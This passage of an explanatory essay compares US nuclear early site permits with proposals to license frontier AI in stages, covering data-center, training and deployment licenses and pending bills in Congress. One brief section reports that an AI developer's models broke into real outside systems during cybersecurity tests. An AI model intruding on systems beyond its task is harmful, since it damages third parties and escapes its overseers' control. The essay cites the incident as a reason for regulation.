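# Early site permits for nuclear reactors as a model for licensing AI in stages

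## How an early site permit works

An early site permit is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) approval of a site for one or more nuclear power plants. The holder needs a separate NRC license to build or run a reactor, and may apply for it years later or not at all. The NRC created the permit in 1989 so that a power company could settle questions about earthquakes, floods and evacuation routes before choosing or paying for a reactor. Some proposals for regulating advanced AI would similarly divide approval into separate decisions on the data center, the training of a model and the model's release.

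### The two-step license and what replaced it

Before 1989, a company that wanted a nuclear plant needed two approvals under Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). It obtained a construction permit, built the plant and then applied for an operating license. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), applicants submitted certain important information for the construction permit and added more detail for the operating license.

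Under this order, reviewers might not get the full design until the plant was largely built, and a successful objection at that point would waste most of the investment. Regulators also reviewed a site only as part of an application for a particular plant, so a company could not get a binding decision on a site without first committing to a reactor.

On April 18, 1989, the NRC issued Part 52, which added a new licensing route alongside the existing one in Part 50. It was meant to resolve safety and environmental issues early and to encourage standard designs. Part 52 splits the licensing decision into approvals that a company can obtain separately. An early site permit covers the site. A design certification covers a standard reactor design, independent of any site. The NRC adds each certified design to its regulations as an appendix, and had done so for four designs by early 2006. A combined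 license authorizes a company to build and operate a plant under one license instead of two. An application for a combined license may rely on an early site permit, a certified design, both or neither. An early site permit can also support a construction permit under Part 50.

Before 1989, a company could already get an early opinion on a site from the NRC's staff through a lighter review. Under a provision known as Appendix Q, the staff would take comments from other agencies and the public, then report on whether the site seemed suitable. That report does not bind the Commission (the five-member body that heads the agency) or the official who presides over a later hearing. Part 52 gave companies a way to get a binding decision.

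### From application to permit

The rules for the permit are in Subpart A of Part 52. The current text, *Early Site Permits* in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes amendments the NRC adopted in April 2026. Anyone who could apply for a construction permit or a combined license may apply for an early site permit. The application has two main documents, a site safety analysis report and an environmental report.

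The safety report describes the site's boundaries, geology, earthquakes, weather and water, nearby factories and military bases, and the area's present and projected population. The applicant must consider the most severe natural events recorded in the area and add a margin, because the records are short and imprecise. The report also gives the number, type and heat output of the reactors the site might hold, or a range of possible reactors, and the maximum radioactive and thermal discharge from each.

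The central calculation for an early site permit is a dose test. The applicant assumes that an accident releases radioactive material from the reactor core into the containment, the sealed structure around it, while the plant is running at the highest power contemplated. The applicant then estimates how much would leak out, allowing for any cleanup systems, and uses local weather data to work out where it would travel. A person anywhere on the boundary of the exclusion area, the zone immediately around the reactor, must not receive a radiation dose of more than 25 rem (0.25 sievert) in any two-hour period after the release begins. The same limit applies farther out, at the outer edge of the low population zone, but it covers the dose received over the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

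Even a decision about the site alone requires some assumptions about the reactor to be built there, because power level, leak rate and cleanup systems depend on the plant.

The applicant can choose how much of its emergency planning to settle. At a minimum, it must identify any physical feature of the site, such as a single road out, that could seriously impede an emergency plan, and propose a remedy. It may also ask for approval of major features of a plan, such as the exact size of the planning zones, or submit a complete plan with the tests that will later show whether it works. An applicant that submits a complete plan must make a good-faith effort to get local, state and federal agencies to certify that the plan is practicable and that they will take part. If they refuse, the applicant can offer its own plan showing how it would protect the public.

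The NRC uses the environmental report to prepare its own environmental impact statement. Under section 52.21, neither document has to assess the benefits of building the reactor or compare it with other sources of energy. If the applicant leaves those subjects out, opponents cannot raise them at the hearing. The agency can therefore approve a site without deciding whether a reactor should be built there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Early Site Permits, Standard Design Certifications, and Combined Licenses* (2003), a proposed rule, explained that an applicant could address alternative energy sources in the permit application or defer them until a later license application relied on the permit. In July 2026, the NRC proposed an overhaul that would dramatically cut the scope and length of its environmental reviews, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

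The application also goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel that Congress established, which reports on the parts that concern safety. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to focus the committee on safety-significant issues, including those that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

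Two different proceedings are called hearings. One is mandatory, even if nobody objects to the application. Congress required it for construction permits in 1957, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also applies the requirement to early site permits because it regards such a permit as "a partial construction permit". For decades, the NRC used this hearing to check that its staff's completed review was adequate. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) replaced that check with a public meeting, which the staff will hold near the proposed site about 30 days after accepting a complete application for review. The NRC argues that the public can now speak early, when its information is useful, and that a second formal review of the staff's work is unnecessary. The drawback is that an uncontested application no longer gets that second review.

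The other proceeding is the contested hearing, in which members of the public challenge specific points of safety, security or environmental impact before a presiding officer. The June 2026 policy does not change the right to request one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) limited the hearing provisions in Subpart A to contested hearings. It also removed the wording in section 52.24 that made a hearing and the advisory committee's report preconditions for issuing a permit, though the NRC must still send the committee the application.

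Before issuing the permit, the Commission must find, among other things, that there is reasonable assurance the site conforms to the law and the agency's regulations, and that approval would not endanger public health and safety. The permit records the site characteristics, the design parameters and any terms and conditions. It can also allow some preliminary work on the land. A holder who does that work but never uses the site must restore it, and the permit stays in force only for that purpose.

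### Planning for a reactor nobody has chosen

In its 2003 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that an applicant "does not know what type of nuclear plant it will build". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked for a separate provision for undecided applicants. The agency refused because it expected every applicant to be undecided. Each applicant would have to assume design parameters for the range of reactors it might want, so that the permit would be likely to cover the one it eventually chose.

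Such a set of values is usually called a plant parameter envelope. For each property, the applicant takes the most demanding value among the candidate designs. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Heat output (megawatts) | Cooling water used (liters per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 600 | 240 |
| Design B | 750 | 200 |
| Design C | 800 | 220 |
| Envelope | 800 | 240 |

The envelope takes its heat output from design C and its water use from design A, so it matches no plant on the market. If the site passes with both values, it should pass on these two counts with any of the three designs, and with any design developed after the applicant filed that stays within those values. The limit is sometimes the smallest value rather than the largest. For the height of a release, the lowest candidate sets the limit because gas from a low vent reaches the ground nearby in higher concentrations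 than gas from a tall stack.

Now suppose the company returns ten years later with an 850-megawatt design. The design is outside the envelope, so the company needs either a variance, which is permission to depart from a value in the permit, or a new review of the site. The larger reactor could still be safe there, but the NRC has to redo the calculation because its earlier approval covers nothing above 800 megawatts. Suppose the original analysis found a dose of 20 rem at the boundary for the 800-megawatt case. If the release grows in proportion to power and nothing else changes, the new dose is 20 × 850/800, or 21.25 rem, which is still under the limit. If the original dose had been 24 rem, the new dose would be 25.5 rem and the design would fail.

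A 700-megawatt design that used 260 liters of water per second would also fall outside the envelope, despite its modest power. An applicant can make this less likely by proposing a wider envelope, but it then has to show that the site is suitable at the wider values, including some that no plant may ever reach.

The reactor must also suit the site characteristics, which are facts about the place, such as how strong its earthquakes might be. Even a small reactor does not fit the site if its design cannot withstand those earthquakes.

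### What finality closes and what it leaves open

Under Section 52.39, when the Commission considers an application for a construction permit or combined license that relies on an early site permit, it must treat as resolved the matters it resolved in the site permit proceeding. Without this rule, the agency could start its review again when the company applied to build a reactor, and the earlier work would be worth little. The wording does not limit this protection to contested matters, so a question that only the staff examined is generally as settled as one that was litigated.

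While the permit is in effect, the Commission may change its site characteristics, design parameters or conditions only on one of these grounds:

- The permit or the site does not comply with the regulations and orders that applied when the NRC issued the permit.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety, or of the common defense and security.
- An update to the emergency-planning information makes the change necessary.
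- The applicant has asked for a variance, and the Commission grants it.

The first ground for changing a permit is compliance with the rules in force when it was issued. If the NRC tightens its siting rules in the permit's sixth year, the new rules alone do not reopen the site; the agency would have to show that adequate protection required the change. A change whose benefits merely exceeded its cost would not qualify. Section 52.39 also requires the staff, before requesting information, to show that the safety significance of the issue justifies the burden of the request, unless the staff is checking compliance with the existing permit.

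Despite the permit's finality, opponents can still raise some issues when the company applies for its license. They may argue that the chosen reactor does not fit the site characteristics or design parameters, that the holder has not met a condition of the permit, or that a variance is unwarranted. The applicant must also update its emergency planning information, and opponents can litigate emergency planning if the new information substantially alters the basis for an earlier conclusion or is enough to justify new conditions.

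Opponents may raise any significant environmental issue that the permit proceeding did not resolve. They can reopen a resolved issue about the effects of building and running the plant only if someone has identified significant new information. For instance, if the original review had accepted the plant's use of river water, repeating the old objection would not be enough, but records of a large and lasting fall in the river's flow might well be.

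Outside the licensing case, any person may also petition the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke the permit. The Commission must consider the petition before construction starts and decide whether it calls for immediate action, but any change it requires must meet one of the grounds listed above.

Finality also restricts the permit holder, which cannot change the permit without the Commission's approval. A license applicant that wants a variance from the permit must request it in the application, and the Commission judges the request by the same technical criteria used for an original permit. Once the Commission issues the construction permit or combined license, it grants no more variances for that license.

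### How long the permit lasts

A permit lasts 10 to 20 years. If the company applies for a license before the permit expires, and the NRC accepts the application for review in time, the permit remains valid in that proceeding after its expiry date. When the NRC grants the license, the parts of the permit that the company relied on become part of the license.

A company's application for a construction permit or combined license may rely on an early site permit that the NRC is still reviewing. The company does this at its own risk, because the NRC may refuse the early site permit, and the application could then no longer rely on it.

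The holder can apply for renewal between 12 and 36 months before the permit expires, and must update the old information. If the application is on time, the permit stays in force until the Commission decides. The Commission grants renewal if the site still meets the law and the regulations that applied to the original permit, and if any new requirement it wants to add is justified on one of three grounds. Two of these, adequate protection and compliance with the original regulations, also apply during the permit's term. The third applies only at renewal, and allows a requirement that would substantially increase protection if the gain justifies the cost. Each renewal lasts 10 to 20 years, plus any time remaining on the old permit. If the Commission refuses renewal, the holder or anyone else can submit a new application that corrects the problem.

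Dominion Energy Virginia is seeking a 20-year renewal of the early site permit for its North Anna site, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (August 2026). Renewal may not continue in this form, because the NRC proposed in July 2026 to stop requiring an expiration date on these permits. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) lists the change among 17 key provisions of a much larger rule, which the agency had not issued in final form by early December. The change would save permit holders the expense of renewing. But renewal is the only scheduled occasion when holders must update their site data and the Commission can ask for improvements that are worth their cost, so a permit with no end date would need another occasion for both.

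## The case for approving AI in stages

A reactor cannot expose anyone to radiation before it is built, so an early decision about its site mainly helps the company that wants to build there. Supporters of staged approval for AI argue that a model, by contrast, can do serious harm before its developer releases it, so a license required only at release would come too late.

### Risks before release

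One such harm is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The weights are effectively a single computer file, and Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, points out that whoever steals the file gets the model without paying to train it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of a frontier model that is trained in a poorly secured data center and then stolen by a competing country. A regulator that first examines the model when its developer applies to release it cannot undo the theft.

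Security rules therefore need to apply before there is anything to steal. They may still fail against the strongest attackers. Salvador cites RAND, an American policy institute, which found current practices inadequate and doubted that even large investments would reliably keep out a determined state.

Models can also do damage while developers are testing them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Members of Congress now cite such break-ins as a reason for federal rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other firms. A license that covered only public release would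 not have governed those tests. But the incidents support regulating tests and internal use more than they support licensing training, because a test can be dangerous even if the model's training broke no rule.

A late refusal would also be costly, as it was for reactors before 1989, though Smith does not make this argument. Turning down a training plan would cost everyone far less than refusing a trained model. In 2024 Salvador put the cost of the most capable models at over $100 million each and cited a projection of $1 billion by 2027. If a regulator made its first decision after a developer had spent that much, the developer, its investors and its customers would press the regulator to find a way to approve the model.

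This argument is weaker for AI than for reactors. A developer whose model fails its final review can often retrain part of it or offer it to a smaller group of users, and Salvador's scheme allows for both. A power company cannot alter a finished reactor so easily and cannot move it to another site.

Investors could also learn from early decisions what the regulator has settled. A lender to a new data center would want to know whether the building qualifies for training frontier models before paying for the chips. The decision would be much less useful to the lender if the regulator didn't have to stand by it, as finality requires the NRC to do with a site permit. If the regulator could reopen the question at any time, the lender would know only that the regulator had no objection so far.

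### Licensing the data center first

Proposals to license the development of AI models as well as their release date from at least 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) listed several ways to enforce safety standards, including "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper notes that not all of them endorsed every claim. One of the paper's main concerns was that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, which is a reason to examine a model during training as well as before release, and to doubt that any approval given before training could be enough on its own.

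The same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework for advanced models. As Salvador describes it, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment.

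Smith, then a policy analyst at RAND, set out the stages more fully in January 2024. Smith divided the development of a frontier model into acquiring and setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and argued that regulators could require a license for each stage. In Smith's example, based on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a data-center license approving its facilities for training frontier models. OpenAI would then apply for a development license to train a particular model in one of those facilities and, once the model was finished, a deployment license to offer it to customers.

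Each license would carry its own conditions. The data center might have to use secure hardware. The developer might have to limit which employees could access the weights, guard against insider threats and test the model's capabilities at regular intervals during training. After release, the developer might have to monitor what users asked the model and how it answered, because Smith thought many models would probably show new capabilities and weaknesses even after careful testing.

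Smith was open to fewer than three licenses. A regulator could issue one license before development began and require the developer to keep meeting its conditions. Or it could license only deployment, and refuse a license to any model the developer had trained insecurely. The second option would give developers a reason to take care during training without adding another approval, but the regulator might discover poor security only after someone had stolen the weights.

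Smith's data-center license is the closest parallel to an early site permit. It covers a place, and the regulator grants it before considering the particular model a developer wants to train there. One approved facility could presumably serve many training runs, much as one approved site may hold several reactors. But the parallel appears accidental. Smith does not mention reactor licensing, and no AI proposal appears to name the early site permit as its template.

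Smith also leaves out the rule that gives a site permit most of its value, which is that the regulator generally can't reopen issues it has already settled. Under the proposal, the regulator could review Microsoft's security again when OpenAI applied to train a model, and again when OpenAI applied to deploy it. Smith suggests that speed may be the regulator's most important attribute, so that it can "react quickly to unexpected developments". A regulator with the freedom to do that would find it hard to promise that an early decision would last.

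### A scheme based on aircraft certification

Salvador's *Certified Safe* works out the stages in much more detail. It draws mainly on type certification, the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new kind of aircraft after tests on prototypes. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration that would oversee each frontier model through five phases. The developer would need the regulator's approval to pass the gate between each phase and the next.

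In the first phase, called ideation, the developer informally discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computation it intends to use. If the total exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the project enters the full process. The regulator may also bring in a smaller project with unusual features, such as a new type of model. This phase is meant to exempt most projects from the full process.

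In the second phase, before training, the developer applies for a training authorization. A board of independent experts and officials examines the application, which has five parts:

- details of the model, including its structure, its training data and the way the developer plans to offer it to users
- a training timeline that states the amount of computation and how the developer will divide it among the kinds of training
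- estimates of the model's capabilities at several checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training
- safety measures, with a margin in case the model proves somewhat more capable than expected
- the security of the data centers and of any other place where the developer will store the model

The last part contains something like a site permit. The regulator could examine a data center's security for each project, or it could certify the building in advance for models that need up to a given level of security. The levels would depend on the attackers the building could resist, from thieves making a moderate effort to a state's cyber forces. This approval would not depend on any one model, and the data center's owner would know which projects it could accept.

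Once it has the authorization, the developer begins the third phase, training. The regulator inspects the work and compares the results at each checkpoint with the estimates. Meanwhile, the two sides write the rules for the final decision. The regulator leads on a certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet before deployment, and the developer leads on a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them. Writing both during training saves time, since a training run typically lasts several months.

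Salvador's certification basis draws heavily on aviation. FAA requirements can be very exact. Emergency lights, for instance, must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The agency also adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test. If checkpoint tests suggested that a model would be able to browse the internet unaided, the regulator could add a special condition requiring it to obey websites' restrictions on automated visitors. Salvador concedes that some requirements for AI would have to be more abstract, because the technology is new and poorly understood.

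In the fourth phase, the developer runs the planned experiments on the finished model. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them and may add its own. If the model fails, the developer can alter it and redo many of the tests, or propose a more limited deployment. If it passes, the regulator issues two documents that together amount to a deployment license, one stating the permitted uses and the other setting out continuing safety duties.

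In the fifth phase, after deployment, the developer reports harmful incidents and works with the regulator on periodic tests. The regulator also inspects the developer's sites. The developer does not have to renew the approval regularly, but the regulator can suspend or revoke it.

For an investor, the weak point of this scheme is that the developer has to pay for the training run before it knows the full conditions for deployment. The developer and the regulator agree on these conditions, the certification basis, during training and probably finish somewhat later, because the final checkpoints may affect them. Once the list is agreed, the developer has some assurance, since the regulator accepts that a model meeting every item would be ready for deployment. A training authorization gives much less assurance, because it allows the developer to train the model but leaves open whether anyone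 will be allowed to use it.

### Capability estimates and the plant parameter envelope

Salvador's capability estimates serve some of the same purposes as a plant parameter envelope. Both let a regulator approve a project before the finished product exists and later check the product against specified figures. For each checkpoint, the developer predicts the model's test scores and gives a tolerance range around each prediction. The developer must support the predictions with evidence, such as results from earlier models or scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the computation and data used in training.

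Suppose a developer expects its model to score 40 on a test of hacking skill halfway through training and 60 at the end, with a tolerance range of 35 to 45 for the halfway score. The regulator approves security measures suitable for a final score of up to 65. At the halfway point the model scores 52, which is outside the tolerance range. The developer must revise its forecast and now predicts a final score of 75. The approved measures are no longer adequate, so the regulator would require stronger ones, and in an extreme case could stop the training run.

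Unlike a tolerance range, an envelope usually sets a limit in only one direction, so a reactor less powerful than the permit assumed can still fit. If the model in the example had scored 30, below the range, the developer would also have had to revise its forecast, even though a weaker model is presumably less dangerous. The regulator needs to know that the developer understands what it is building, and a prediction that is too high casts doubt on that too.

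An envelope also leaves the choice of reactor open. Salvador's training application requires a full description of one model, so the developer has to make its main design decisions before applying. In this respect, the advance certification of a data center is closer to an envelope than the capability estimates are, because it sets a ceiling that many models could fit under, including ones not yet designed.

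The third difference is when the comparison takes place. A power company can check a reactor design against its envelope before pouring any concrete, but an AI developer can only measure its model partway through training, when the model may already be more capable than its security allows. Salvador's safety margin and frequent checkpoints are meant to catch this problem early.

Developers have similar incentives in both systems. A power company that wants a generous envelope has to justify it. An AI developer that overestimates its model's capability pays for security it does not need, while one that underestimates it risks a pause in training.

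### How the stages correspond

The table below pairs the steps of reactor licensing with their nearest counterparts in these two proposals. No author appears to have drawn any of the links between the first two columns. The last column gives the proposal's own comparison, if it has one.

| Reactor licensing | Nearest AI counterpart | Proposed by | Proposal's own comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | Data-center license | Smith; Salvador, as advance certification | Smith: none. Salvador: FAA approval of aircraft factories |
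| Plant parameter envelope | Capability estimates; security level of a data center | Salvador | None |
| Construction permit | Training authorization | Smith; Salvador | Smith: none. Salvador: aircraft type certification |
| Operating license | Deployment license | Smith; Salvador | Smith: none. Salvador: aircraft type certification |
| Design certification | No separate approval | | |
| Combined license | No counterpart | | |
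| Finality | No general rule | | |

The AI proposals resemble the older, two-step system of reactor licensing more than the one the NRC introduced in 1989. A developer would get permission to train a model and later apply for permission to use it. The NRC could merge the equivalent decisions for reactors because engineers can complete a reactor's design before building it. Regulators would struggle to do the same for AI because much of what they need to know about a model emerges only in testing. Staged approval can catch some problems sooner, but the regulator would still have a major decision to make at the end.

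### Where the bills in Congress put the decision

Three bills in Congress would create a new regulator for frontier AI within the Department of Commerce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ on when a developer would need the government's agreement.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, 2026, would require a license for deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would carry out the verification. This requirement would do little by itself to reduce the risk of theft during training or an accident in a developer's own tests, though other parts of the bill may address those risks.

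The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The tests would cover internal deployment because a company may use a powerful model for its own research long before customers see it.

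The draft also covers development. Hashim and colleagues explain that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to stay within those limits. The center could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

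A limit on inputs would partly resemble a plant parameter envelope, since the company would state a maximum in advance and could then choose any project below it. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Even the revised version that Representative Lori Trahan is now sponsoring contains no binding federal safety standards. The original version of July 2026 would have let developers train and release models without asking permission. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a system in which developers publish their safety plans and the largest hire an outside organization to assess their work continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use only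 after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

Hashim and colleagues mention no license for data centers or training runs in any of the three bills, and no rule making a finding at one stage binding at the next. Such a rule would fit most obviously in the draft SAFE AI Act. A regulator that had tested a model before internal deployment could accept some of those results when the company wanted to release it, and repeat only the tests that the wider use called for. By contrast, under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger remained.

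## The case against borrowing the permit

Nobody appears to have written a critique of borrowing the early site permit for AI. The relevant objections come from related disputes over nuclear treaties, compute thresholds, pre-release testing and the permits for particular reactor sites. Some apply only partly to a site permit for AI.

### Reactors and software

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs too much from nuclear technology to be governed on the same model. AI is useful in almost every industry, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is a weapon. A country that wants a reactor or a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which other countries can withhold. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips into China despite export controls, and better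 algorithms reduce the need for them. A finished model is software that people can copy indefinitely, and companies profit from making it widely available.

This criticism is aimed at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the international effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The commentary doesn't discuss licensing power plants, and one of the models it prefers is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The two nuclear models are easy to confuse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, while Sam Altman suggested an equivalent of the NRC.

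A site permit requires only that the regulator can find and inspect the site, which is feasible for a large data center. The regulator doesn't need to withhold a scarce ingredient. Copying is the more serious difficulty, because a building's license doesn't restrict what someone can do elsewhere with stolen weights.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two fields differ greatly but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the early site permit but a weaker reason to copy it, since Hatz says that transferring a policy directly would require the fields to be much more similar.

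A commentary in The Spectator Australia criticizes US nuclear regulation by contrasting it with the regulation of electricity. It argues that separate rules for each industry's use of electricity have worked better than comprehensive regulation of the technology would have. For nuclear technology, the United States created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to supervise every use of atomic energy, then abolished it in 1974. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same agency, crediting centralized federal oversight with helping private companies commercialize nuclear technology after 1954.

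Neither commentary can show what would have happened under the other arrangement. But the electricity example is partly an example of licensing, because reactors generate some of that electricity. The NRC licenses the reactors, and other bodies write the rules for household wiring. A regulator could likewise license the data centers where companies train frontier models and leave a hospital's use of a finished model to the authorities that already oversee hospitals.

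### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. In their example, a company would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or planned to in the current one. The rules could then reach its hiring, its internal use of models and the protection of its research secrets. The company might have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, so nobody would have to decide when an altered model counted as a new one.

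Their main complaint about regulating models is that compute thresholds are a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 1047, a California bill of the same year. Models of this type gain much of their ability from computation they use while answering a question, which a limit on training computation doesn't cover. Training computation is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted from a checkpoint.

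Some dangers don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Either might be acceptable alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has already left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later.

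A spending test would miss some cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to handle companies that split their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labor law already have ways to treat related firms as one. They are more worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. The test could also leave a gap in site licensing, because a company that rents out data centers but does little AI research might fall below the spending limit while its buildings held the weights of several frontier models.

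The proposal also does not specify what a covered company would have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear-style oversight, including site-specific operating licenses, as the strictest of several options, but they do not endorse it. A law could cover developers based on their spending, then require them to train their largest models in licensed data centers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a training authorization triggered by computation, as in Salvador's scheme, than against a data-center license.

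### Staff, deadlines and incumbents

A company that needs a license has to wait for the regulator, even if the regulator is short of staff. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework designed to limit this wait. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes, not block a model. If the center missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

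Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that this requirement would be weakest when the center was busiest. Developers would still have to publish the findings and could still be liable for severe harm, but liability would not undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead trigger a time-limited extension.

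The NRC's renewal rule also protects companies from delay, since a permit stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. But the NRC has already approved that permit after a full review, whereas under OpenAI's default a model would be released before anyone had finished evaluating it.

Khan doubts that computing costs would be the center's main problem, because testing a model costs much less than training one. The center would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts, on a budget that a draft House bill implied would be about $100 million a year. Rules that sped up hiring would not close the gap in pay. Many of the center's hires would also come from the companies they would evaluate, so Khan wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period between jobs.

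Licensing can also protect established companies. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. A high spending threshold would spare most startups. A data-center license might help them, because a startup could rent space in an approved building without going through its own security review. But the owners of approved buildings could then charge more for access, especially if the regulator was slow to approve others.

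The best reply to the concern about capacity is that the regulator would oversee few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than a new industry of private assessors could. Having so few companies would keep the workload manageable only if the regulator didn't repeat a full review for every small change to a model.

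### Whether one approval leads to the next

Staged approval is meant to stop a bad project before anyone has spent much on it, but it could have the opposite effect if a regulator that has approved a site then finds it harder to refuse the reactor proposed for it.

Public-interest groups have come close to making this charge against real early site permits. When the NRC granted one for North Anna in Virginia, Public Citizen's *Decision to Give Permit for Dominion’s North Anna Nuclear Reactor Is Dangerous* (2007) described the process as a way to "grease the skids" for new reactors. The groups objected that Dominion could reserve the site for 20 years without basing its environmental findings on the reactor it would actually use, and that the review took no account of rapid population growth nearby.

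The dispute over Exelon's Clinton site in Illinois concerned what opponents could argue at the first stage. Public Citizen's *Government Administrative Body Affirms Role of Citizens’ Groups in Licensing Hearing* (2004) reported that a licensing board would hear citizens' groups' case for clean energy alternatives, but not their arguments about energy efficiency, nuclear waste or security. The board later dismissed the groups' intervention, and a court upheld the dismissal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Facility siting*.

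In *Opening Statement*, Barczak (2017) raised the problem of sunk costs on behalf of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wanted a permit for small reactors at Clinch River, where an earlier reactor project had gone billions of dollars over budget before it was cancelled. Barczak urged the TVA to stop "throwing good money after bad", a warning about the TVA's judgment more than the regulator's. None of these statements shows that the NRC approved a reactor it would otherwise have refused.

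The industry replies that a permit commits nobody to build. Duke Energy (2026) says this about its application for the Belews Creek site in North Carolina, which it describes as a way to keep its options open. Duke has also held NRC licenses for two large reactors at its W.S. Lee site since 2016, but in February 2026 it still listed the site only as a preferred location for such reactors. The NRC's *Early Site Permit Applications for New Reactors* likewise describes site approval as independent of any application to build. Even a member of the North Anna coalition acknowledged that Dominion would need another license, which opponents could challenge.

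That answer addresses the commitment to build, but not the complaint that dividing a review can leave questions unanswered. An applicant for a site permit may put off comparing nuclear power with other energy sources. When the TVA later applied to build a small reactor at Clinch River, the NRC's supplemental environmental statement also omitted the comparison, because the project's stated purpose was to demonstrate that particular technology. Opponents could not count on the comparison being made at the later stage, although the permit did not cause the omission.

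Momentum could be a bigger problem for AI because developers could spend more of the money before the regulator decides. In 2004 Public Citizen put the cost of preparing and reviewing a site permit application at about $14 million. The second reactor at the TVA's Watts Bar plant cost $4.7 billion, more than 300 times as much, so a power company can abandon a permitted site at a relatively small loss. A data center full of chips is a major investment, and its owner could have made much of it before seeking permission for a training run. The owner could limit the loss from a refusal by using the chips for other work, and a regulator could reduce the pressure to approve by reviewing the design before construction.

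### Speech, statutes and entitlements

Approval in stages would also have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it could, but they warn that a careless law might fail in several ways, including by violating the First Amendment's protection of speech. They expect courts to protect the algorithms people write to train models, and probably the text people use models to produce, but not the weights. Requiring a license before release could then be a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it occurs.

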